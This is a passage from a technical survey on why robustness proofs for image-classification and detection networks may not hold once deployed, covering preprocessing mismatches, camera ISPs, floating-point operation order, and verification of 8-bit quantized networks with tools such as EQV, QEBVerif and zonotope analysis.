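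The table shows the losses for four of the networks, in percentage points of accuracy for the classifiers and in points of mean average precision for the detector. Mean average precision measures how well the detector predicts both labels and boxes.

| Network | Decoder, worst case | Resizing, worst case | Colour conversion | All changes combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet (classifier) | 0.42 | 9.31 | 0.20 | 9.97 |
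| ResNet-50 (classifier) | 0.98 | 1.69 | 0.09 | 3.95 |
| Swin-Base (classifier) | 0.30 | 1.27 | 0.97 | 3.59 |
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 (detector) | 0.02 | 3.15 | 0.10 | 10.67 |

*SysNoise* highlights its largest drops, 9.97% in classification and 10.67% in detection. Resizing causes almost all of the classification drop, but the network is an extreme case, built for a chip with 320 kilobytes of memory. In the detector, resizing lowers performance by at most 3.15 points. Most of the remaining loss comes from changes inside and after the network, so the detection drop is a poor measure of preprocessing's effect.

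A network's accuracy can fall when it is run with different resize software from the one used in training, even if both resize methods have the same name. A ResNet-50 trained with Pillow's bilinear resize reached 76.6% accuracy when tested with the same software, 75.3% with OpenCV's bilinear resize and 72.1% with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour resize.

The team also tried adversarial training, a standard way to improve robustness inside a norm ball by training a network on the most harmful small perturbations that can be found. It had limited effect, and on two networks most of the losses grew, including those from changes of decoder and resizing method. This suggests that robustness in a norm ball does not carry over to software differences, likely because these differences can be large at edges. Halfway between a black and a white pixel, bilinear interpolation gives a mid-grey, while nearest-neighbour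 gives black or white, a difference of at least 127 levels. Choosing the resizing method at random during training worked better. The resulting ResNet-50 scored between 75.8% and 76.4% with all six methods tested.

These models date from 2023 or earlier. Larger networks of the same family usually lost less, so current ones may be less affected, but later measurements still find large effects. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (Shocher, October 2026) compared shrinking 50 photographs from 2,047 to 255 pixels in one step and in five. The extra steps changed 2% of a ResNet-18's predictions with Pillow's Lanczos filter and 34% with scikit-image's cubic method. Random noise of equal strength often changed at least as many predictions, so the scaling errors are not unusually harmful for their size. A car is also unlikely to use five steps, although two are plausible if the ISP and the preprocessing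 software each scale the image.

Two other results come from outside driving. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) reports an average error of 16.59 millimetres when the software padded ultrasound images to preserve their proportions. With the same trained models, the error was 49.45 millimetres when the software stretched the images to fit, because the squashed heads always measured too small. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that skipping a resize lowered one detector's score from 0.91 to 0.53 (0.5 is equivalent to guessing) on pictures from one generator.

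### Differences between image signal processors

An image signal processor (ISP) is harder to study than an image library because its operations are specific to the manufacturer and, as Zhang and colleagues note, users do not know how its hardware modules behave. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues therefore compared whole phones in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020). They mounted five phones in front of a screen in a darkened room, photographed the same pictures with each and ran one network on all the photographs. Accuracy was similar across the phones, at 59% to 64%, but for 14 to 17% of the pictures the network was right with at least one phone's photograph and wrong with another's.

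To isolate the ISP, they processed the same raw files with two programs, Adobe Photoshop and ImageMagick. The network reached 50.0% accuracy on Photoshop's images and 54.8% on ImageMagick's. It was right on only one of the two versions in 14.1% of cases, so it was right only with ImageMagick in about 9.5% and only with Photoshop in about 4.7%. These changes largely cancel out in the overall accuracy. For the same reason, the accuracy losses in *SysNoise* probably understate how many answers changed, which matters because a robustness proof is about individual answers.

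Changing the compression format produced 9.66% disagreement in the same study. Processing identical JPEG files on five phones produced only 0.64%. Cidon and colleagues traced this disagreement to the phones' JPEG decoders, and it disappeared when they used PNG, a lossless format. Converting raw files from two phones with one shared program reduced disagreement by only 11.5% on average. One explanation they offer is that the raw files had already passed through part of each phone's image signal processor. The rates for car cameras may be quite different, since the study used phones, photographs of a screen and a network that was often wrong.

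Because of the tone curve, a bound on raw values does not translate into a single ε after the ISP. A typical curve takes brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and raises it to the power 1/2.2. An increase in the raw value from 1% to 2% of the maximum then raises the output by about 12 levels out of 255, while an increase from 90% to 91% raises it by about 1. The same sensor noise is therefore about ten times as large in a dark part of the output image as in a bright one.

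Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) tested automotive image signal processors (ISPs) in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* and found that the same perturbation can mislead a classifier behind one ISP but not another. An ISP can destroy, amplify or create a harmful pattern. Attackers can also exploit image scaling, because visibly different full-size images can reach a network as identical arrays, as Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues show in *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026).

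### Extending the proof to preprocessing

Resizing, colour conversion and normalization are linear apart from constants, rounding and clipping. An engineer can add them as layers in front of the network and state the specification for the full-size image, with ε in ordinary brightness levels. This avoids the unit mistake and gives a tighter result than enlarging the radius. If each full-size pixel can change by up to 8 levels, bicubic halving can raise one resized pixel by 12.5 levels. It cannot raise every pixel that much at once, because a full-size pixel with a negative weight in one sum has a larger positive weight in a neighbouring one. Away from the borders, average brightness rises by at most 8 levels. The enlarged ball includes an image that is 12.5 levels brighter throughout, so the proof could fail because of an image that resizing cannot produce from any allowed input.

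Including preprocessing in the proof makes the verifier's input much larger. A full-HD colour image has 6.2 million values, compared with 8,112 in the input to the cut-down YOLOv2 detector used in the verification competition. A specification over a few physical parameters θ reduces the number of uncertain inputs, but the verifier still has to compute bounds for the full-size pixels.

Non-linear steps need separate bounds. Rounding moves a value by at most half a level. Clipping to the range from 0 to 255 is a function with two bends, a kind that verifiers already handle inside networks. JPEG is much harder to bound. Suppose the encoder rounds the strength of every wave pattern to a multiple of 10. Each strength is then off by at most 5, but the 64 errors in a block can add up to an error of 35 levels at one pixel, although the typical error is about 3. Most proofs would fail with a bound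 that wide. For a proprietary ISP, engineers have no formula to bound. They could train a substitute model, but they would then have to bound the substitute's error, as with a learned camera model.

The alternative is to make both pipelines identical. *MLModelScope* (Dakkak, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a text file called a manifest to list the software versions and the preprocessing steps in order. Some of its models include the preprocessing steps, so users cannot leave one out. This works well when both pipelines use the same library, but a car may decode images on a special chip, and matching settings across libraries does not guarantee matching results. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026), a speed comparison, switched off anti-aliasing in two libraries to align them and still lists differences in cropping and rounding. The library version also does not determine the ISP's settings. *Edge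 AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) argues that engineers should treat the whole input pipeline, including the ISP, as part of the environment the model runs in.

Accuracy tests are a poor way to check that two pipelines match. When Dakkak and colleagues swapped red and blue, six networks lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy but still classified at least 59% of the images correctly. Leaving out a cropping step lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 2 points, which a tester could easily put down to chance. Engineers can detect such errors at once with a bit-exact comparison, in which they run the same stored raw frames through the development software and the car's software and check that every number in the two arrays is equal. If some numbers differ, they can enlarge the ball by the largest difference, though the caveat about samples for errors in g applies here too.

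For some steps, an exact comparison of two programs can replace testing on sample images. Cakiroglu and colleagues observe that many resizing programs use whole-number weights. Two such programs with the same weights and the same rounding rule return the same result for every image. Normalization usually produces floating-point numbers, whose last digits can depend on the processor, so the exact comparison may have to stop just before normalization.

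## Floating-point arithmetic and the order of operations

Even if the car's software delivers exactly the array that the verifier analysed, the network's scores may differ from those in the proof. The proof covers the theoretical network f, which uses exact arithmetic, but the car's processor normally uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they could change the network's decision when the margin is also tiny, and a verifier returns "true" for a margin of 0.0000001 just as it does for 5.

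### Rounding

A floating-point number has a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent that sets its scale. Single precision (float32) has 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits, and double precision (float64) has 53, or about sixteen decimal digits. After every addition or multiplication, the processor rounds the result to a number that the format can hold.

Szász and colleagues illustrate the effect with 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. Just above 2^24, which is 16,777,216, single precision can hold only even numbers. The sum 16,777,217 falls halfway between two of them, and the usual rule for ties rounds it down to 16,777,216. Subtracting 2^24 then leaves 0. Double precision can hold 16,777,217 exactly, so the result is 1.

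Evaluated from left to right in single precision, 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1, but 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Depending on the order, single precision can give three different answers to a four-term sum whose true value is 2.

| Order of operations | Result in single precision |
|---|---|
| ((2^24 + 1) + 1) − 2^24 | 0 |
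| (2^24 + 1) + (1 − 2^24) | 1 |
| ((1 + 1) + 2^24) − 2^24 | 2 |

Neurons in a trained network rarely add numbers of such different sizes. But each neuron may sum hundreds or thousands of products, and every operation can introduce a relative error of up to 2^−24, about 6 parts in 100 million.

### Why the order changes

A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and combines the partial sums. How it splits and combines them depends on the kernel, the small program that performs the operation. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Nvidia's cuBLAS library chooses among many kernels based on the chip and the shape of the matrices. That shape depends on the number of images in a batch. If a car normally processes the images from eight cameras together and one camera fails, the scores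 for the other seven images may change slightly.

Nvidia's tensor cores, the circuits that multiply small matrices, cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest number, and the undocumented details vary between chip generations. Results can also vary between ordinary processors. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) notes that the number of parallel additions depends on the hardware, and that the software picks a kernel at run time after detecting the processor's features. Compilers can reorder operations too.

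Sources disagree about whether the order of operations changes between runs on the same chip. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that the software and the input shapes fix the order, except in kernels that use atomic additions, where parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) expect reordering even when the software's determinism settings are on. Their method, *TAO*, checks whether a remote computer ran the agreed network, but they calibrate its error thresholds by comparing different GPUs, which is weak evidence about repeated runs on one chip. A car maker can run the network on the same stored frame many times and compare the results bit by bit, but this could miss an order that occurs rarely.

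### The deployed verification problem

Because the order can vary, Szász and colleagues treat the output of the deployed network r as a set: r(x′) contains every list of score differences z that has a nonzero chance of occurring for the input x′. The deployed verification problem is to prove that

for every representable x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, and for every z in r(x′), z ≥ 0.

"Representable" restricts the inputs to numbers that the car's format can hold. The second "for every" is the harder part, because the property must hold even for the least favourable order of operations, while the standard specification concerns only the exact value f(x′). Neither specification implies the other. If a rival class leads by a tiny amount in exact arithmetic, rounding can turn its lead into a tie, so that r satisfies the condition although f violates it.

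Verifiers also round their own calculations. A common safeguard is interval arithmetic with outward rounding, which rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so the resulting interval always contains the exact value, whatever the order of operations. Szász and colleagues study when the interval also contains the value the deployed network computes, using the simplest possible case, a sum of known constants.

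Their positive result applies when the order is known and deterministic. Suppose the verifier adds in the same order and precision as the car. At each addition, if the car's two numbers lie inside the verifier's two intervals, the car's rounded sum lies inside the verifier's new interval, because the verifier rounds outwards. This holds at every step, so the final interval contains the car's result. If the order can vary, the verifier can still get valid bounds by using the order that produces the lowest result for the lower bound and the order that produces the highest result for the upper bound.

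The guarantee can fail if the verifier doesn't account for the order of operations in the deployed system. Suppose the verifier computes (1 + 1) + 2^24. Every step is exact, so its interval contains only 2^24 + 2. If the car computes (2^24 + 1) + 1 in single precision, it gets 2^24, which lies outside the interval. The verifier would then confirm that the sum is greater than 2^24 + 1, but the car's result would violate that property.

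Sorting the numbers does not solve the problem. For 2^24 and three copies of 1.25, adding from largest to smallest gives 2^24 + 6, while adding from smallest to largest gives 2^24 + 4, so a verifier that sorts in decreasing order misses the lowest result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard in general. More advanced methods that track formulas instead of intervals have the same problem, because for a sum of constants they reduce to intervals or something very similar.

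To test this in practice, they ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on networks they had manipulated to behave normally in some computing environments and misclassify almost every image in others. In PyTorch, one of these networks classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly when a GPU processed ten at a time, but 0.11% when the same GPU processed one at a time.

All ten configurations failed two of the four tests: none detected the change of behaviour between single and double precision, and none passed the hardest test involving the order of additions. All ten passed the easiest order test and four passed the intermediate one, which the team attributes partly to luck. None of the eight computing environments triggered the misclassification in the hardest test, so the failures on that test concern an order that is possible but did not occur. The experiments prove that these verifiers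 are not sound for deployed networks, but are weak evidence about networks that engineers train in good faith.

### False proofs for ordinary networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found false proofs for networks with ordinary trained weights. They took 64 images, half handwritten digits and half CIFAR-10 photographs, for which the complete verifier MIPVerify had proved robustness. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just prove robustness, then searched the norm ball for an image that the network, as it actually ran, would classify differently. They tested each image with five implementations of convolution available in PyTorch, and the search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

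Jia and Rinard reject the precaution of proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the difference is large enough to cover the rounding error. Looser verifiers seemed to offer better protection, perhaps because their looseness could absorb such errors. CROWN, which does not try to find the exact minimum margin, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard had to construct a special network to make it produce a false proof.

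Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this possibility on a particularly cautious kind of certifier. A Lipschitz constant L is a limit on how fast the margin can change: between two inputs a distance d apart, it changes by at most L × d. The certifier computes L once for the whole network and accepts an input x if

margin at x > L × ε.

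For example, if the margin is 0.5, L = 1.2 and ε = 0.3, the margin can fall by at most Lε = 0.36, so the class cannot change. Distance is Euclidean, and L is usually a large overestimate.

The certifier came from earlier work by Tobler and colleagues. It has a machine-checked proof of correctness and computes with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors. Murray still found false certificates for all three of the certifier's original networks, which were trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and CIFAR-10. He stopped after 30 counterexamples per network. The false certificates arise because the certifier analyzes f, while the network runs in floating point.

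These counterexamples occur only at radii between about 4×10^−8 and 2×10^−6. The standard radii for the three networks are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, at least 70,000 times as large. Murray also searched at the standard radii, using ordinary test images and allowing only whole brightness levels, and found no counterexample to any certificate. Such a search can miss counterexamples, but there is good reason to expect few or none, because rounding errors in float32 are tiny and most images pass the check with room to spare. In half precision (float16), which keeps 11 binary digits, the counterexamples appeared at radii from about 4×10^−4 to 9×10^−3, well below the standard radii.

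The result changes if an adversary chooses the weights. Murray altered the MNIST network so that its rounding errors grew about a million times larger, while its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard radius, and for 24 of them Murray found an image within that radius that the network classified differently. The corresponding counts were 204 for Fashion MNIST (2.5% of the certificates) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9%). All three counts are minimums because the search was not exhaustive.

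Rounding is therefore unlikely to be the weakest point of a robustness proof for an engineer who trains a float32 network and runs it on standard hardware. A manufacturer that buys trained weights from a supplier has more reason to worry, because the certifier cannot tell the altered network from the original. In both cases, the certificate depends on the size of the rounding errors, which the certifier never checks.

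### When a proof about f carries over to r

An engineer can close this gap with two bounds that hold for every input in the ball. The first, γ, is a lower bound on the real-arithmetic margin. The second, δ, is an upper bound on the absolute difference between any score of r and the same score of f, for every possible order of operations.

Let c be the original class and j any rival. For every input x′ in the ball,

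- f's score for c exceeds its score for j by at least γ,
- r's score for c is at least f's score for c minus δ,
- r's score for j is at most f's score for j plus δ.

Subtracting the third line from the second gives

r's score for c − r's score for j ≥ γ − 2δ.

The class is therefore preserved whenever γ > 2δ. The factor of 2 is there because the two scores can move towards each other.

Suppose f gives "stop sign" a score of 3.20 and "speed limit" 3.15 at the worst point in the ball, so γ = 0.05. If δ = 0.01, the car's score is at least 3.19 for "stop sign" and at most 3.16 for "speed limit", and the sign keeps its class. If δ = 0.03, the scores could be 3.17 and 3.18, so the proof no longer applies. The rule is only a sufficient condition, so the class may still be correct. The errors could be smaller than δ or could move both scores in the same direction.

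A property that compares one output with a fixed threshold needs a margin of only δ. For example, the stop-sign proof requires a confidence above 0.5. If r's confidence differs from f's by at most 0.001, the engineer can ask the verifier to prove a confidence above 0.501 instead. For a classifier, the engineer can require every score difference to exceed 2δ rather than zero. Existing verifiers can handle both properties, provided their own calculations are sound.

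The rule does not depend on what causes the deviation, so it applies equally to a network with low-precision weights. The difficult part is finding a δ that is valid for the whole ball. Yao and colleagues found that the errors they measured in individual operations of transformers, a common type of network, were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the guaranteed limits. If the guaranteed δ is 0.03, the real deviation could easily be below 0.0003, and the rule could then reject a safe network. But the largest error in a sample is not a guaranteed limit either. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) traces the errors to systematic differences between kernels, so engineers cannot assume that they average out like independent random noise.

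### A guaranteed bound and its cost

Murray computes a guaranteed limit on the deviation from a standard result in numerical analysis. If a neuron adds n products whose absolute values sum to S, the rounding error is at most

((1 + u)^n − 1) × S,

apart from a minute term for numbers close to zero. Here u is the largest relative error of one operation, 2^−24 in float32. This holds for every order of additions, so nobody has to find the worst one. For 1 + 1 + 2^24, the limit is about 3, which covers the missing result 2^24. With 1,000 products and S = 50, it is 0.003 in float32. In float16, where u is 2^−11, it is about 31, which is useless.

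Murray then carries the deviation through the network one layer at a time. The limit D after layer k is

D(k) = α(k) × D(k−1) + β(k),

where α(k) is the most that the layer can amplify an existing deviation, and β(k) is the new rounding error that it adds. Both use values that hold for every input in the ball. If the first layer adds 0.00001, and the second can double a deviation and adds 0.00002, the limit after two layers is 0.00004. At each layer, the method also checks that no number can exceed the largest value that the format can hold.

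The new certificate requires

margin at x − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

The margin at x is now the one that the floating-point network computes. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ bounds it at every other point in the ball. Both terms are necessary because only the real-arithmetic network has a Lipschitz constant, so the proof has to convert the floating-point margin to a real-arithmetic one at x and convert back at x′. With a margin of 0.5, L × ε = 0.36, E₁ = 0.02 and E₂ = 0.03, the result is 0.09 and the certificate holds. In the transfer rule, γ is 0.5 − 0.02 − 0.36 = 0.12, and E₂ replaces 2δ.

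The method rejected every false certificate that Murray found, but it also rejects some inputs that may well be robust. The table gives the share of test inputs that the method certifies in float32. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and used measurements from that run to tighten the bounds without losing the guarantee.

| Data | Real arithmetic | With rounding bound | With bound and measurements |
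|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

Accounting for rounding error lowers the certified percentage only slightly, except for CIFAR-10. Counting only images that the network also classifies correctly, the CIFAR-10 figure falls from 35.95% to 16.96%, and measurements raise it to 27.52%. The size of the input values relative to ε matters more than the size of the network, because large inputs produce large rounding errors and a small ε goes with a small real-arithmetic safety margin. This ratio is 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same architecture but loses only 1.16 points,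 so network size does not explain the difference.

GPUPoly, an older verifier that accounts for rounding, loses far more certified accuracy. Murray's setup favored GPUPoly because it undercounted the float32 errors and covered a smaller set of perturbations, but the share of CIFAR-10 images both certified and classified correctly still fell from 41.26% to 3.00%. On MNIST, the share fell by less than half a percentage point.

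The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory behind Murray's method, but the certifier is a separate, formally unverified program of about 2,000 lines of Python, written with the help of AI tools. Its real-arithmetic part gives the same results as the verified certifier on the three original networks. The assurance for the part that handles rounding comes from careful auditing, so a coding mistake there could still produce a false certificate.

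The guarantee also assumes that the processor follows the standard rounding rules. Murray ran the networks with a simple single-threaded program that follows them, and avoided the TensorFlow library because it replaces extremely small numbers with zero. His theory does not yet cover kernels that merge several operations or accelerators with reduced precision, both of which a car might use. The method certifies nothing in float16. The tests included only networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Murray expects the method to extend to convolutions, which the car's detector would need, but has not tested this.

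### Specifying the arithmetic

In most verification work, the specification does not state which arithmetic the network uses. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard file format for specifications, had no way to state it. Their new version lets the user declare a number type such as float32, and the same framework can also define a real-number version of the problem. However, declaring a type does not specify the order of operations.

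Earlier editions of the annual verification competition allowed small violations of the specification in counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both answers could count as correct. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 rules, which require the input to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input with one fixed version of the software ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 10^−4, the tool still gets full points, but its answer cannot overturn another tool's proof.

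Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no definition of a valid counterexample works for all implementations in such borderline cases. The competition also sets no minimum margin for proofs, so a property can count as proved with a margin below 10^−4. The developers of one entrant, PyRAT, describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. It finished third, so a verifier can apparently account for rounding and still be competitive.

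*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines a network once in the proof assistant Lean and can then interpret that definition with real numbers, float32 or intervals. This makes it possible to state precisely how f relates to a float32 version of the network. GPU kernels remain outside the proof, and TorchLean marks them as unverified.

Engineers can also change the deployed network to make the proof easier. If they fix the hardware, the kernels and the batch size and avoid atomic additions, a verifier can follow the known order of operations, as in the positive result by Szász and colleagues. This suits a car better than a data centre, because the manufacturer chooses the chip and the software, but every update that changes a kernel requires a new check. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) instead proposes that the embedded device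 compute with real numbers to whatever precision is necessary, so that r matches f. A simpler option, already common in cars, is to use 8-bit integers, whose sums are the same in any order if they do not overflow.

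## Quantization to low-precision numbers

Converting a network to 8-bit integers removes most of the variation caused by the order of additions, but it changes the network far more than float32 rounding does. For numbers around 6, the rounding error of a typical 8-bit format can be about 100,000 times that of float32. Engineers accept this because small integers need less memory and energy. Tesla's driving computer runs 8-bit networks, as Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*.

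### Scale, zero point, rounding and clamping

Quantization turns a real number v into a small integer q:

q = clamp(round(v/s + z)).

The scale s is the distance between neighbouring values that the format can represent. The zero point z is the integer that stands for zero. Clamping replaces any result outside the integer range with the nearest end of that range. The software recovers an approximation of v by computing s × (q − z).

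Suppose the values run from −6 to 6 and are stored as 8-bit integers from 0 to 255. The step s is then 12/255, or about 0.047. With z = 128, the number 1 becomes 149.25, which rounds to 149 and reads back as 0.988. Inside the range, the rounding error is at most half a step, or about 0.024. The number 9 would become 319, so clamping replaces it with 255, which reads back as 5.98. The clamping error is about 3 in this case and about 54 for the number 60, and it grows without limit as values move further outside the range.

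A range from −60 to 60 would avoid both errors, but its steps would be ten times as coarse. Engineers usually choose the range by running the network on sample inputs and recording the values that occur. *ProCerDCL* (2026), a statistical method for checking compiled networks, used 64 samples to calibrate its simulated 8-bit networks. An image captured on the road, or another image in the norm ball, may produce values that no sample did.

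Inside the network, a quantized neuron subtracts the zero points, multiplies integer weights by integer inputs and adds up the products. This sum is a whole number. The software then multiplies it by

M = (weight scale × input scale) / output scale,

adds the bias and the output's zero point, rounds and clamps. If the sum is 2,570 and M is 0.01, for instance, the result before the last steps is 25.7, which becomes 26.

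### How errors spread through the layers

In *QEBVerif* (2022), Zhang, Song and Sun break down the error that a neuron passes on:

error = quantized weights × inherited errors + weight errors × original inputs + bias error ± half a step.

One worked example uses a toy network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Its weights and hidden values are rounded to multiples of 0.25, so a weight of 1.2 becomes 1.25. For a small range of inputs, the error at the first hidden neuron lies between −0.194 and 0.133. Most of that comes from rounding the neuron's own result, which can add or subtract up to 0.125. At the output, the error lies between −0.245 and 0.118.

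The range contains only 49 possible inputs, few enough to run both networks on all of them. The actual errors lie between −0.152 and 0.002. The bounds are valid but loose because they assume every neuron has its worst error at the same time. In a larger network, this looseness builds up from layer to layer.

Rounding can also erase small contributions. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to a running value. Soltanalian (2026), in *When Can Depth Replace Precision?*, gives an example in which fifty corrections of 0.02 should bring the value from 0 to 1. With a rounding step of 0.047, each correction rounds to 0, so the value stays at 0. Soltanalian proposes carrying the lost remainder over to the next layer.

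### Why the original proof does not carry over

Rounding can move a score across a decision boundary in either direction, and extra bits do not always help. The number 0.33 becomes 0.5 when rounded to the nearest half, 0.25 to the nearest quarter, and 0.375 to the nearest eighth. If the right decision requires a value above 0.3, rounding to the nearest half or eighth preserves it, but rounding to the nearest quarter does not.

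Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, showed that the same can happen to robustness. Around one input, their small example network is robust with one or three binary places but not with two. They also trained a network of 890 neurons on handwritten digits and compared proofs about its real-valued version with exact results for its quantized versions. The comparison covers 244 images, with changes of one or two brightness levels per pixel.

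| Bits | Real-valued network robust, quantized network not | Quantized network robust, real-valued network not | Median time for an exact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% | 18 min |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8 h 58 min |

Most of the 25% comes from images that the 6-bit network misclassified even without any change, which an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed. The network classified 73.4% of the unchanged images correctly and was both correct and robust on 69.7%, so at most 3.7% were correct but open to attack. That leaves at least 21 of the 25 percentage points to the misclassified images. At 8 bits, the 2.9% is seven images, and at 10 bits, the 0.4% is one image. Robustness generally improved with more bits, but some digits were robust at 7 bits and open to attack at 9 and 10.

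Average accuracy, which SysNoise used to measure the effect of 8-bit inference and other changes, can hide such shifts. Giacobbe and colleagues also trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores. The largest possible gap between the predicted scores of two students who differed only in gender was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 at 6 bits, while the average error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points. An attacker can also train a network to behave normally at full precision and show a hidden behaviour only after quantization.

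### Verifying the integer network directly

The most direct remedy is to verify the quantized network itself, without involving the original. Giacobbe and colleagues translated every bit operation of the quantized network into logic and gave the result to a general-purpose solver, whose running times are in the table. For a convolutional network of 2,238 neurons, the solver handled 6 bits but reached its 16-hour limit on every image at 7 bits.

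Huang and colleagues describe a faster tool, EQV, which models the scheme that the PyTorch library uses. It represents each operation by exact constraints on whole numbers. For rounding, if u is the value before rounding, the result y must be a whole number with

u − 0.5 < y ≤ u + 0.5,

and only one whole number fits. Clamping becomes a maximum followed by a minimum, each with a yes-or-no variable that selects the case. The solver then looks for an image in the norm ball that gets the wrong class. If there is none, the property holds for the integer network, with no allowance for quantization error.

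EQV tries two shortcuts before running this exact search. One computes an interval for every neuron, widening it by half a step at each rounding, which is sometimes enough to prove the property. The other looks for a counterexample by following the slope of the scores. Rounding makes that slope zero almost everywhere, so EQV keeps the rounded values but uses the slopes of the unrounded function. The shortcuts make EQV up to 100 times faster than the exact search alone, and it handles networks more than twice as large as earlier exact methods did.

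This route suits a small network that is close to its final form. If the engineers change the scales or the number of bits, they need a new proof.

### Bounding the difference

Alternatively, one can keep the proof for the original network and use a second tool to prove that quantization changes no score by more than δ for any input in the norm ball. By the rule from the previous section, the quantized network then predicts the same class throughout the ball if the proved margin is greater than 2δ.

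QEBVerif finds δ by bounding the difference between the two networks layer by layer, using the error formula above. This can give a tighter bound than computing a range for each network's score and subtracting the two. If both scores run from 2 to 5, subtraction allows a difference of 3 in either direction, even when the networks never differ by more than 0.1 on the same input. QEBVerif's more precise version keeps the bounds as formulas in the network's inputs for as long as possible. If the resulting bound is too wide, a solver searches both networks together for an input that exceeds the permitted error.

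One test used a network from ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. For a small range of inputs at 8 bits, subtraction gave an error range 3.57 wide and proved none of 25 properties, while QEBVerif's formulas gave a range 0.01 wide and proved 24. At 4 bits, subtraction gave the narrower range, 0.70 compared with 145.7 for the formulas, because the large rounding terms accumulate in the formulas.

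The table shows results from the same fast stage for handwritten digits at 8 bits. Each pixel may change by up to 3 levels, and each network has 150 properties, which permit errors between 1 and 8.

| Hidden layers | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, 8-bit | Average width of error range | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 neurons | 96.92% | 96.77% | 1.02 | 136 |
| 2 of 100 neurons | 97.07% | 97.00% | 2.14 | 108 |
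| 3 of 100 neurons | 96.71% | 96.59% | 3.48 | 86 |
| 4 of 1,024 neurons | 97.97% | 98.01% | 6.20 | 27 |

Quantization hardly affects accuracy in any of the four networks, but the provable error grows sixfold. If the rival scores have similar ranges, the largest network needs a margin above 6.2 for its proof to carry over. The solver helps with smaller networks. In a test that excluded the largest digit network and the two widest input ranges for ACAS Xu, the fast stage settled 60.19% of the tasks, and both stages settled 88.59%, taking at most an hour per task.

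These results do not yet provide δ for a classifier. In its classification tasks, QEBVerif bounds the error only in the predicted class's score. Quantization may also raise another class's score, so an engineer has to repeat the analysis for every other class or bound the error in the score difference directly.

### The zonotope method

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) uses a different kind of set, the zonotope, to seek tighter bounds. A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. In the two-pixel network from the first section, the pixels are a = 0.5 + 0.1e₁ and b = 0.5 + 0.1e₂. The margin a − b + 0.3 is then 0.3 + 0.1e₁ − 0.1e₂, which cannot fall below 0.1. Additions and multiplications by fixed weights are exact in this form.

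Rounding and clamping together produce a staircase with a flat stretch at each end. The method encloses the whole shape in one sloping strip, which adds one new unknown. Separate strips for rounding and clamping would add two unknowns and fit less closely. A *constrained* version also cuts off the parts of the strip that the neuron cannot reach, such as values below zero. The method computes zonotopes for the original and quantized networks, subtracts one from the other and reads off the largest possible error.

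The team compared this with the formula-based first stage of QEBVerif on ten ACAS Xu networks, around one input point, at 6, 8 and 10 bits. A radius of 3 means each input can change by up to 3/256.

| Radius | Error width, constrained zonotope | Error width, QEBVerif first stage | Time, constrained zonotope | Time, QEBVerif first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
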